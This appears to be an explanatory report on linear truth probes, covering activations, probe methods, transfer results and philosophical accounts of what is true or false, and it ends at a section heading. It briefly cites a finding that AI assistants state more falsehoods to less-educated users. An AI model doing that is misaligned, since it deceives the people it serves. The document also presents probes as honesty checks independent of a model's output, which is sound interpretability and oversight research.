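# What linear truth probes detect in language models: the truth of single statements or a feature of kinds of claims

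## What is a linear truth probe?

A linear truth probe is a simple classifier meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's internal state rather than the text it writes. A researcher gives the model a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", records a list of numbers that the model computes while processing it, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The probe classifies the statement as true if the total is high and false if it is low. The researcher sets the weights using statements already known to be true or false. The probe is called "linear" because it uses a weighted sum. A weighted sum can compute very little by itself, so if the probe classifies new statements well, the model's numbers must already contain something close to the distinction between true and false.

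Ignorance is not the only reason language models produce falsehoods. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites the finding that AI assistants output more falsehoods when the prompt contains the biography of a less educated user. A probe that detected truth would provide a check that does not depend on what the model writes. But if the probe detected something that only accompanies truth in its training examples, it would work on statements like those examples and fail on others, possibly without any sign that it had failed.

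### From text to activations

A language model first cuts a text into subword tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training.

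These vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, and the model turns the vector at the end of the stack into probabilities for the next subword token. Every position in the text has its own running sum. An activation here means the vector at one layer and one position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations, from which the researcher has to choose one.

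The choice of position depends on how information moves through the model. Inside each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other positions into each vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sports and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. In models that generate text, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. The activation at "Paris" in "The city of Paris is in France." therefore cannot contain information from the later word "France", so it cannot reflect whether the sentence is true. The full stop comes last, so its activation can draw on the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give this as their reason for probing the final position, as earlier studies had done.

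Marks and Tegmark used a technique called patching to test whether the full stop actually carries information about the whole sentence. They gave a model two labelled statements as examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and prepared a second prompt that differed only in having "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the Chicago prompt, swapped in one saved activation at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model towards answering "TRUE". As expected, swaps at the city's name had an effect, and so did swaps at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. But swaps at the last word of the statement and at its full stop also moved the answer. Neither position contains the city's name, so the activations there must hold information about the statement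 as a whole, and the model's later answer depends on it.

Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that activations at the full stop represent whether the statement is true. They preferred the full stop to the last word because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all the statements ending in "China" together whether true or false. However, in the largest model they tested, the full stop played this role for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

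### Two ways to choose the weights

Both standard probes take an activation $x$, with the average activation of the training set subtracted, and compute a score $\theta \cdot x$, a weighted sum of its entries. They convert this score into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The probe labels a statement true if this number is above 0.5. The weights $\theta$ also define a direction in the space of activations, called the probe's truth direction. The two probes differ in how they find this direction.

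Logistic regression searches for it. The procedure adjusts the weights until $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$ comes as near as possible to 1 for the true training statements and to 0 for the false ones, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The mass-mean probe involves no search at all. One averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and subtracts:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

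Li and colleagues had already used this difference to push a model's activations towards truthful answers; Marks and Tegmark turned it into a classifier.

A toy case with two numbers per activation shows both at work. The activations below are invented.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Mass-mean score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (9, 7) | 20 | 7 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (3, 1) | −4 | 1 |
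| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (7, 3) | 12 | 7 |
| Hanoi is in Vietnam | true | (5, 5) | 4 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru | false | (5, 7) | 4 | −1 |
| Lima is in Egypt | false | (−1, 1) | −20 | −7 |
| Cairo is in Vietnam | false | (3, 3) | −4 | −1 |
| Hanoi is in France | false | (1, 5) | −12 | −7 |

The true activations average (6, 4) and the false ones (2, 4), so the mass-mean direction is (4, 0). The average of all eight is (4, 4). Subtracting that from the Paris-in-France activation gives (5, 3), so its score is 4 × 5 + 0 × 3 = 20. When a straight line can separate the two groups perfectly, logistic regression converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between them, which here is (2, −1). Its score for the same statement is 2 × 5 − 1 × 3 = 7.

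Suppose a new statement, "Tokyo is in Japan", has activation (6, 3). Subtracting the average leaves (2, −1). The mass-mean score is 8 and the logistic score is 5. Both $\sigma(8)$ and $\sigma(5)$ exceed 0.99, so both probes classify the statement as true. Another statement, "Oslo is in Chile", has activation (5, 8). The mass-mean probe gives it a score of 4 and wrongly classifies it as true, with $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$. The logistic probe gives it a score of −2 and correctly classifies it as false, with $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$.

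Logistic regression is the better method for sorting these statements. It gives the second number a weight even though that number has the same average for true and false statements. In this toy data, some feature unrelated to truth moves activations along the diagonal, raising both numbers together, and the second number lets the probe subtract that disturbance from the first. Marks and Tegmark object that the resulting direction is no longer the one along which truth shifts the activation. Adding (4, 0) to the average activation for false statements gives the average for true ones, but adding a multiple of (2, −1) cannot.

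For test statements of the same sort as the training data, the mass-mean probe makes a similar correction, using $\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$, where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the activations spread around the average of their own group. In the toy case, this changes the weights to roughly (2.2, −1.8), and the probe classifies all eight statements correctly. For other sorts of statement, where the spread may differ, the probe uses the plain difference $\theta_{\text{mm}}$.

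### Accuracy, AUROC and transfer

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe labels correctly. With equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50%. In the toy case, the plain mass-mean probe gets six of the eight right, or 75%.

Unlike accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where one puts the cut-off between "true" and "false". It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The toy data contain 16 such pairs, and the mass-mean probe gets 14 points out of 16, an AUROC of 0.875. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value of 0 means that every true statement scores below every false one, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly but with the wrong sign.

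Transfer is a probe's performance, by either measure, on a kind of claim absent from its training data. A kind of claim is a class of statements alike in form, subject matter or type of truth, such as affirmative statements about where cities are. For example, we measure transfer when we train a probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about arithmetic. Testing it on city statements held back from training only checks whether it has memorised its examples.

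### The model case: *The Geometry of Truth*

Others had built truth probes before Marks and Tegmark. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) found a direction without labels by requiring the probabilities of opposite answers to add to one. Their method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small non-linear network that reached 71% to 83% accuracy on topics it had not seen, depending on the model. Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each attention head of a model, and the best one reached 83.3%. Critics soon pointed out basic failures, such as on sentences containing "not", and suspected that these probes had found something other than truth.

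*The Geometry of Truth* tried to settle that suspicion with cleaner data. Its models are now dated (the LLaMA-2 family of 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), but later work has kept reusing its datasets and method.

Each dataset deliberately uses one template and one topic, so that little varies within it except truth. The templates are "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". The last two have 1,980 statements each, with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. There are also negated versions of the city and Spanish sets, and two sets of 1,500 statements that join two city claims, one with "and" and the other with "or". Marks and Tegmark also tried to remove other cues to whether a statement is true. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the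 true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the "and" set, each half is independently true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the whole statement is true half the time. For harder tests, they used three messier collections from other researchers, the largest with 31,960 statements.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that truth probes detect plausibility. A model trained to predict text can be expected to represent how probable a text is, and true sentences are often probable. Truth and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a statement correlated at 0.95 in the Spanish set and 0.85 in the city set. To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on a control set of 10,000 passages that make no factual claim. Each passage ended in either the most likely next subword token or the 100th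 most likely, and the probes learned to separate the two kinds. If truth probes detected only plausibility, these probes should have done as well as they did. The control probes did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on sets where truth and probability diverge. These include the negated sets (the correlation for negated Spanish statements was −0.89), because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model rates "France" the most probable country.

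In the transfer tests, probes were trained on one or two sets and tested on all the others. Probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger" and "smaller", labelled more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in the two larger models, whichever method had produced the weights. It's hard to name a superficial feature that comparisons of numbers share with statements about the meaning of Spanish words. However, the Spanish set is an easy test, since it is the one set where the plausibility probe also succeeded.

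The results depended heavily on model size. In the smallest model, the activations for number comparisons grouped by surface features such as the presence of "eighty". In the middle-sized model, true and false statements separated, but along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A direction that tracked whether the first number is larger would produce this pattern, because the first number is larger in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" statements. The two sets separated along a common direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. The mass-mean probe performed worse than logistic regression in the smallest model and matched it in the larger ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded that models come to represent truth linearly "at sufficient scale".

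Their last experiment asked if the model makes any use of the direction. They showed the model two labelled Spanish examples and then a third statement to judge, and while it processed that statement they added the probe's direction to the activations around its last word and full stop. They had scaled the direction so that, by the probe's own score, it would carry the average false statement to the average true one. With $PD$ for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's answer, plus and minus signs for true and false statements, and a star for the altered run, the effect is

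$$\frac{PD^{-}_{*} - PD^{-}}{PD^{+} - PD^{-}}$$

A value of 0 means that the addition changed nothing. At 1, the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. The reverse experiment subtracts the direction from true statements. A selection of the results:

| Training data | Probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
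|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

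In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mass-mean probe and a logistic regression probe trained on statements about cities classify statements about Spanish words with similar accuracy. The mass-mean direction flips most of the model's judgement about the Spanish words, but the logistic regression direction hardly changes it. So a probe's accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that the model's answers depend on the probe's direction.

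In the bottom row, a mass-mean direction computed from text that was neither true nor false moved false statements 0.70 of the way to "true". Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and plausibility in the Spanish set may be responsible, and they list the result among their open questions. Because they ran every intervention on that set, the interventions are poor evidence that a probe's direction represents truth rather than plausibility. The control probes' failures on negated statements are stronger evidence. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed".

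### Truth of the input, correctness of the output

All these statements were written by somebody else and given to the model. A related line of research, which Poulis and colleagues distinguish from their own, trains probes to predict whether the model's *own answer* is correct. Both kinds of probe can use the same arithmetic. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes a difference of means from fifty labelled examples, much as a mass-mean probe does, but the labels record whether the model's answers were correct.

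A model's output can be correct even when the input statement is false. For example, a model asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true may correctly answer "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark exclude a related case from their study, in which a prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly and the text continues with "Paris is in Egypt". That statement is false, but it follows the instruction.

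Azaria and Mitchell tested one classifier on both statements supplied to a model and sentences the model had generated. Using the 20th layer of Facebook's OPT-6.7b, the classifier labelled 71% of the supplied statements correctly on average, but only 60% of the 245 generated sentences. Some of the drop came from the cut-off for labelling a sentence true. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labelled about 70% of the generated sentences true, when fewer than half were. Raising the cut-off to about 0.9 increased accuracy to 66%. Even so, accuracy on supplied statements can't substitute for accuracy on generated sentences, or the reverse. Here, "truth probe" means a probe for the truth of the input.

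Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities gives a high score to "The city of Lyon is in France". On the statement-level reading, the probe detects that the statement is true. On a kind-level reading, it detects something else shared by true statements of the kind it was trained on, such as the close association between a city and its country. That feature goes with truth within one kind of claim but need not do so outside it. For example, Lyon and France are just as closely associated in "The city of Lyon is not in France", which is false.

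## What sort of thing is true or false?

On the statement-level reading, a truth probe detects whether the statement given to the model is true. But "statement" can mean a string of words, one particular use of that string, or what somebody says by using it. If a sick person and a healthy person both write "I am ill", the string is the same but only the sick person's claim is true, so a probe that responded only to the string would mislabel one of the two claims. Philosophers call anything that can be true or false a truth-bearer, and they disagree about what the truth-bearers are. The different candidates suggest different tests for a probe.

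### Types, tokens and occurrences

A note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" contains two words or four, depending on whether we count types or tokens. Liebesman explains in *Types and Tokens* that the note has two word types, the repeatable words "remember" and "homework", and four word tokens, the individual inscriptions on the paper. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced these terms in 1906, observing that an ordinary page contains about twenty instances of "the", although English has only one word "the". A token in Peirce's sense is a single event or a single object in one place at a time. Nobody can see a type on a page or hear one in a voice, and philosophers usually take types to be abstract objects.

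The same distinction applies to whole sentences. A sentence type is the repeatable string of words, and an occurrence is one use of it in a context. Philosophers normally call the occurrence a sentence token, but "token" can be confusing here because people who work on language models use it for pieces of text, in both of Peirce's senses. For example, a model's vocabulary is a list of subword token types, while the length of a prompt is the number of token occurrences in it.

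It isn't always obvious when two strings belong to the same type. Miller points out in *Types and Tokens* that most English speakers would recognise "color" and "colour" as the same word. But a language model receives the two spellings as different input, so for probing it is safer to count two sentences as the same type only if they match letter for letter.

### The case for and against sentence types

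Sentence types are plausible truth-bearers. If every use of "The whole is greater than the part" is true, it seems unreasonable to deny that the sentence itself is true. But if sentence types were truth-bearers, "I am ill" would be both true and false once a sick person and a healthy person had each said it. Quine (1960) makes the same point in *Word and Object* with "The door is open", whose truth depends on which door the speaker means and when they say it.

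One solution is to keep the sentence type but make its truth relative to a speaker and a time. "I am ill" is then true *for Ann at noon* if Ann is ill at noon. Quine notes that this has the advantage of covering cases where Ann stays silent, but he finds it awkward to keep specifying the speaker and the time.

Occurrences avoid the problem, since each one has a speaker and a time. When Ann says "I am ill", her utterance is either true or false. But the occurrence has to be the use of the words, not just the physical marks. Spartacus would say something true by holding up a placard that reads "I'm Spartacus", while anyone else would say something false with the same placard.

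The main objection to saying that occurrences are what is true or false is that there aren't enough of them. There is presumably a truth about the sum of two 1,000-digit numbers that nobody has ever added, and it was presumably a truth before there were any speakers. But if only occurrences can be true, this truth doesn't exist until somebody writes the sum down. One could reply that the sentence *would* be true if somebody used it, but then the bearer of the truth is something that doesn't exist.

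Probes only receive statements that somebody has given to a model, so unsaid truths matter little for them. The difference between a type and its occurrences matters much more, but a probe can reflect it only to a limited extent, because a model computes its activations from text. If Ann and Ben each enter only "I am ill" into the same model, it computes the same activations for both, and no probe can give the two statements different labels. A probe can respond to the context of an occurrence only if the relevant part of that context appears earlier in the text, since activations contain no information from later positions.

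### Eternal sentences

Quine's own remedy was to look for sentences whose truth value doesn't depend on who uses them or when, which he called eternal sentences. We can turn "The door is open" into one by replacing the present tense with a date and time, and "the door" with a description that fits only one door. Mathematical sentences are often eternal already, as are reports of single events that identify the people, places and times involved. "The Times has come" is not eternal, because it becomes true when the day's newspaper arrives and is false again the next day until the new edition comes.

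Quine also had an answer to the problem of unsaid truths. He treats a sentence as a mathematical sequence of characters, and each letter as the class of its own inscriptions. The word "cat", for example, is the set of pairs {(c, 1), (a, 2), (t, 3)}. People have written every letter, so no letter is an empty class, and a sentence that nobody has written is still distinct from every other. An eternal sentence about the sum of two huge numbers can therefore exist, and be true, without anybody having used it. If a sentence were instead the class of its utterances, all unuttered sentences would be the same empty class.

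This works if there is a sentence for every truth. Quine saw no purpose in allowing for truths that no sentence could express. But a finite alphabet produces only countably many finite strings, and there are uncountably many real numbers. If there is at least one truth about each of them, there are more truths than sentences.

The sentences in the standard probing datasets are nearly eternal in Quine's sense, since almost every one has the same truth value each time it occurs. A few depend a little on context. "The city of Paris is in France" could be about Paris, Texas, and "The city of Strasbourg is in Germany" was true in 1900. But these exceptions are so rare that a probe that had only learned to respond to the right strings would score as well as one that took context into account, however large the dataset. To tell the two probes apart, researchers need sentences whose truth value varies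 with context.

### What a sentence means and what it says

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in the 1950s that people use sentences to make *statements*, and that the statements, rather than the sentences, are true or false. If one person says "I am over six feet tall" and another says "I am less than six feet tall", the sentences have opposite meanings but the speakers don't contradict each other. Conversely, "The author of *Waverley* is dead" and "The author of *Ivanhoe* is dead" differ in meaning, but Walter Scott wrote both novels, so on Strawson's account a speaker makes the same statement about him with either sentence.

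A sentence can also fail to make a true or false statement. Strawson's example was a remark about the present King of France, when France has no king. A linear probe can't reflect this directly, because it computes a score for any activation. It will place "The King of France is bald" somewhere on the scale from false to true.

The philosopher David Kaplan later gave a more exact account of the difference between what a sentence means and what it says. Mankowitz (2024), in *One “True” Meaning*, summarises it in terms of three things. The *character* of an expression is its standing meaning, which linguistic convention fixes. Its *content* is what a particular occurrence expresses in a context. Its *extension* is what results from evaluating the content against the facts, and for a sentence this is a truth value. Formally, a character $\chi$ is a function that takes a context $c$ and returns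 a content, and a content is a function that takes a circumstance $w$ and returns an extension:

$$\text{truth value} = \big(\chi(c)\big)(w)$$

Suppose that on Monday Ann has flu and Ben is well. The sentence "I am ill" has the same standing meaning for both, roughly that the speaker is ill at the time of speaking. If Ann says it on Monday, its content is *that Ann is ill on Monday*, which is true. If Ben says it on Monday, its content is *that Ben is ill on Monday*, which is false. If Ann were well on Monday, the content of her statement would be the same, but it would be false.

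There are two ways to change the truth value of an occurrence of a sentence without changing its words, and an experiment on probes should keep them separate. Suppose the text before "I am ill" introduces Ann as the speaker. Replacing Ann with Ben changes the claim that the sentence expresses. Keeping Ann but describing her as healthy preserves the claim and changes the facts that determine whether it is true. A probe might respond correctly to one of these changes but not respond to the other.

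Sentences with different standing meanings can also express the same content. When Ann says "I am ill" and Ben tells her "You are ill", both say that Ann is ill.

### Propositions, and how to count them

Ann and Ben have both expressed the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the things that are true or false in the first instance and that different people can believe, doubt or assert. On this definition, an utterance is true only because it expresses a true proposition.

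The best reason to believe in propositions is that they make sense of some simple reasoning. Charles believes everything Thomas said, and Thomas said that cats purr, so Charles believes that cats purr. The inference is obviously valid, and the natural explanation is that there is one thing, that cats purr, which Thomas said and Charles believes. A weaker argument is that a sentence and its translation have something in common, so there must be a proposition they both express. The usual reply is that two red things also have something in common, since both are red, but it doesn't follow that redness exists as a further object.

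Propositions have to be more specific than the sentences that express them. Smith looks out of a window in London and believes that it is raining. Ramirez wakes up in Madrid and, going by yesterday's forecast, also believes that it is raining, but it is sunny there. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they must believe different propositions, even though they would use the same words. The place and time must be part of what each believes.

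Propositions also provide a bearer for truths nobody has said. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought that propositions exist whether or not anybody grasps them, in a "third realm" separate from physical objects and private ideas. This makes it hard to explain how anybody comes into contact with them, or why an abstract object should represent the world as being one way or another. More recently, Peter Hanks and Scott Soames have proposed that propositions are types of act. On their view, the proposition that Clinton is eloquent is related to an act of describing Clinton as eloquent much as a tune is related to somebody humming it. This explains how people come into contact with propositions, since they perform such acts all the time, but it makes unsaid truths hard to explain again. Hanks replies that a proposition nobody has ever thought is true if an act of thinking it *would* be true.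 But some mathematical truths may be too complicated for any finite mind to think, in which case no such act is possible.

Quine rejected propositions altogether, partly because he could find no clear rule for when two of them are the same. For sets there is such a rule: two sets are identical if they have the same members. Philosophers who accept propositions have offered several rules:

- On the possible-worlds view, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same worlds.
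- On the Russellian view, named after Bertrand Russell, a proposition is a structure built from the objects and properties that the sentence is about.
- On the Fregean view, a proposition is a structure built from *senses*, which are ways of thinking about those objects and properties.

The views differ on whether "The sign is triangular" and "The sign is trilateral" express the same proposition. A figure with three angles must also have three sides, so the sentences are true in the same worlds and express one proposition on the possible-worlds view. On the Fregean view they express two, because somebody could believe one and not the other. On the Russellian view, the answer depends on whether having three angles and having three sides are different properties. To separate the Russellian view clearly from the Fregean one, we need two names for the same thing, such as "Bombay" and "Mumbai".

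| Pair of sentences | Possible worlds | Russellian | Fregean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sign is triangular" / "The sign is trilateral" | one proposition | two, if the properties differ | two propositions |
| "Bombay is in India" / "Mumbai is in India" | one proposition | one proposition | two propositions |

The two sentences in each pair have the same truth value whichever view is right, so a probe that detected truth perfectly would give them the same label. But a model, like a person, might have learned that Mumbai is in India without learning that Mumbai and Bombay are the same city. A probe could then give the two sentences different labels and still accurately detect what the model represents as true. The Fregean view describes this situation most naturally.

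The possible-worlds view looks too coarse to describe what a model has to represent. Marks and Tegmark trained some of their probes on comparisons such as "Ninety is larger than sixty". Every true comparison of this sort is true in all possible worlds, so on this view all the true comparisons in their data express a single proposition, and all the false ones express another. But a model that can tell whether ninety is larger than sixty may well get a different comparison wrong.

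To test whether a probe gives the same label when a statement is reworded, it is reasonable to start with pairs so close in meaning that nobody who understood both could accept one and reject the other, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is located in France". If a probe labels these two differently, the difference can't be explained by saying that they express different propositions.

### Three things that "kind" can mean

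The kind-level reading is about kinds of claim, which are classes of different sentences, such as affirmative statements about where cities are. The word "kind" can mislead because it also applies to other things. A sentence type is a kind in one sense, since "I am ill" has many uses as its instances. Sentences can also be about kinds, such as tigers and mosquitoes.

Statements of this last sort are called generics. Some describe a kind as a whole, such as "Dodos are extinct", since no individual dodo can be extinct. Others, such as "Tigers are striped", generalise about the members of a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains that these differ from claims with "all", "most" or "some" because they give no information about how many members have the property.

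A generic sentence can be true even if it fits a smaller share of its kind than a false one does. Leslie, in *Generics*, contrasts "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" with "Books are paperbacks". People accept the first, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the virus, and reject the second, although more than 80% of books are paperbacks. Similarly, "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "Ducks are female" is false, even though only female ducks lay eggs.

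There is no agreed explanation of what makes a generic true. One group of theories holds that a generic describes what is normal for a member of the kind. This explains why "tigers have stripes" is true, since a tiger without stripes is abnormal. But "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is also true, even though a mosquito with the virus is abnormal. The linguist Ariel Cohen proposed that the mosquito sentence is true because a randomly chosen mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than a randomly chosen insect of another kind. Leslie objects with an imaginary case in which fleas carry the virus slightly more often than mosquitoes do and come to outnumber all other insects. On Cohen's theory the mosquito sentence would then be false, though people could still catch the virus from a mosquito.

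Another approach is to consider the property itself. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) describe "striking property" generics, which are true of only a few members of a kind, and give "Pit bulls attack children" as an example. Carrying a dangerous virus is a striking property, unlike being a paperback, which would explain why people accept the mosquito sentence and reject the one about paperbacks. Sterken has argued elsewhere, however, that ordinary speakers are mistaken about the mosquito sentence. Anyone who includes generics in a probing dataset therefore has to assign some labels that experts dispute.

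Language models may also misinterpret generics. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on reasoning such as "Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; therefore Tweety flies". The conclusion is reasonable until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. They found that most of the models either failed to distinguish such provisional reasoning from strict deduction or treated generics as claims without exceptions. Newer models may do better. But if a model interprets "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", it may represent the sentence as false, and a probe that labels it false would then correctly reflect the model's interpretation.

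A generic such as "Tigers are striped" is a single statement about a kind of animal, with a single truth value. It is not itself a kind of claim. "The city of Paris is in France" is about a particular city, but it belongs to the kind of claim that Marks and Tegmark used most. The kind-level reading concerns the range of statements over which a probe's feature correlates with truth. A probe could be reliable for statements about individual cities and useless for generics, or the reverse, and either result would fit this reading equally well.

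### Could truth itself differ between kinds of claim?

So far, we have treated truth as one property and asked whether probes detect it or something that accompanies it. Some philosophers, called alethic pluralists, deny that there is only one. "Dogs are mammals" and "Corndogs are tasty" may both be true, but the first seems true because it corresponds to a fact, and the second seems true in some thinner sense. Metaphysical alethic pluralists, such as Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch, hold that different subject matters have different truth properties or different concepts of truth.

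Pluralism about truth would make a probe's failures harder to interpret. Suppose a probe works on geography and fails on matters of taste. On the ordinary view, truth is the same property in every subject, so the failure suggests that the probe detects something that merely correlates with truth in geography. A pluralist could answer that the probe detects what truth in geography consists in, and that truth about taste is something else.

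Mankowitz examines a related claim that is easier to test. Linguistic alethic pluralism is the view that the *word* "true" expresses different contents in different contexts, because it is either ambiguous, like "bank", or context-sensitive, like "I". Linguists have standard tests for both.

One test for whether a word has two meanings is to look for a sentence that sounds contradictory but has a consistent reading. Someone looking at a river can say "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" without contradiction, because "bank" has two meanings. If "true" had one meaning for facts and another for taste, then "'Chaplin is funny' is true, but it is also not true" should also have a consistent reading. The philosophers Boscolo and Pravato, whose version of the test Mankowitz favours, found no such reading.

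Another test uses a word once where two uses are needed. "ATM machines are found in banks, and water voles are too" sounds like a bad joke because "banks" has to mean both financial institutions and riversides. "That Chaplin is funny and that Chaplin died in 1977 are true" doesn't sound like a joke. Mankowitz acknowledges that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because words with closely related meanings often pass the test. For example, one can hear of a book and then pick it up at the library, although one hears of a literary work and picks up a physical copy.

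She therefore adds her own argument. "Dog" can mean any member of the species or only a male. It has to mean the species in "Dogs can become pregnant at twelve months" and males in "Dogs mature later than bitches", and readers can recognise which meaning they have chosen. If "true" were ambiguous, readers should also notice themselves choosing different meanings for it in "No statements about humour are true" and "It's true that corndogs are tasty", but it is far from clear that they do.

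Mankowitz uses a different test for context-dependence, looking for a sentence that can be true when one person says it and false when others do. "I am a philosopher" passes because it is true only when a philosopher says it. Boscolo and Pravato tried to construct a parallel case in which Chaplin is funny but somebody speaks falsely by calling "Chaplin is funny" true. They didn't find the result convincing.

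Mankowitz knows of only one survey that directly probes ordinary speakers' intuitions about "true". In 2022, Reuter and Brun told participants a story in which Jill tells Robert she will go to a party. Robert later says she is there, but she has changed her plans. Asked whether Robert's answer was true or false, 59.6% chose "true". Reuter and Brun suggested that some people use "true" for what fits the facts and others for what fits the rest of a person's beliefs. But the figure didn't differ significantly from 50%, and Mankowitz points out that confusion about the task could produce the same split. She concludes that there is currently no evidence for linguistic pluralism and that such evidence is unlikely to emerge. She allows for one exception, paradoxical sentences such as "This sentence is not true", where ordinary intuitions may be no guide.

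Her case about the word "true" is persuasive, but much of metaphysical pluralism is compatible with it. It counts against the claim that people have several *concepts* of truth, since one would expect those concepts to show up in how people use the word. But Wright has always denied that the word is ambiguous, and there could be several truth properties even if the word has one meaning.

Still, pluralism can explain only some of a probe's failures, because it divides truth by subject matter. "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Lyon is not in France" have the same subject matter, so a probe that works on affirmative statements about cities and fails on negated ones can't have found the truth property for geography.

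Unlike pluralists, deflationists hold that "true" is only a convenient device, and that there is nothing more to the truth of "Snow is white" than snow being white. If they are right, true statements share no substantive property for a probe to detect. But a model could still have a single truth direction. In learning to predict text, it might come to mark the statements it treats as correct, whatever makes each one correct, and a probe could detect that mark.

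### What each answer predicts

The table below, which is original to this report, shows what a probe should do if it tracks each candidate. The predictions for occurrences and propositions are compatible. Two utterances that express the same proposition about the same facts can't differ in truth value, so a probe that labelled every occurrence correctly would also give the same label whenever a proposition was reworded. The statement-level reading requires a probe to meet both predictions, but they are worth testing separately because an actual probe may meet only one.

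If a probe detects a feature that correlates with truth only within one kind of claim, its AUROC on other kinds should be about 0.5 where the feature is unrelated to truth and below 0.5 where it correlates with falsehood. For example, the association between a city and its country correlates with falsehood in negated statements. Success on a single new kind of claim is harder to interpret, because kinds can be broad or narrow. A probe trained on cities that also works on Spanish vocabulary may have detected truth, or a feature that correlates with truth in all short affirmative statements.

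All four predictions assume that the model has the relevant information and that any context the probe needs appears earlier in the text.

| What the probe tracks | Test | Prediction | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence type | Put the same sentence after different contexts | The label stays the same | The label follows the truth value as the context changes |
| The truth of the occurrence | Put "I am ill" after text that describes the speaker as ill, then after text that describes the speaker as well | The label changes from true to false | The label stays the same |
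| The truth of the proposition | Compare "Lyon is in France", "Lyon is located in France" and "Lyon est en France" | All versions get the same label | The label depends on the wording or the language |
| A feature of one kind of claim | Train on affirmative statements about cities, then test on new ones and on other kinds of claim | High AUROC on the new city statements; about 0.5 or lower on kinds where the feature no longer goes with truth | High AUROC even on kinds where the feature no longer goes with truth |

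## Does a probe follow the sentence, its context or the proposition?

Every probing experiment has a label, an activation and a direction. The label belongs to a sentence type. A researcher marks "The city of Paris is in France" as true once, and the label applies wherever those words appear. The activation belongs to one occurrence of the sentence, because the model computes it from the whole text up to that position. Researchers compute the direction from a whole dataset rather than from any one statement in it.

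A sentence's activations vary with the text placed before it, but its label stays the same. When the probe's score changes, the probe may be wrong, or the label may no longer fit.

Which of the two has happened depends on what the added text does. It can change what the sentence says, as when "I am ill" follows a description of Ann in one prompt and of Ben in another. It can supply evidence, as when a report that the butler was abroad makes "The butler did it" less likely without changing whether he did it. Or it can set up a supposition, a story or a role in which a sentence that is actually false counts as true.

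A probe that detected actual truth should change its label when the sentence makes a new claim with a different truth value. It should also respond to evidence that the model didn't already have, since it can only read what the model represents. The story should not affect its output. A probe that detected whatever the preceding text supports would change its output in all three cases. None of the experiments below changes only the speaker of "I am ill", but several test evidence or role-play.

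### Premises before a statement

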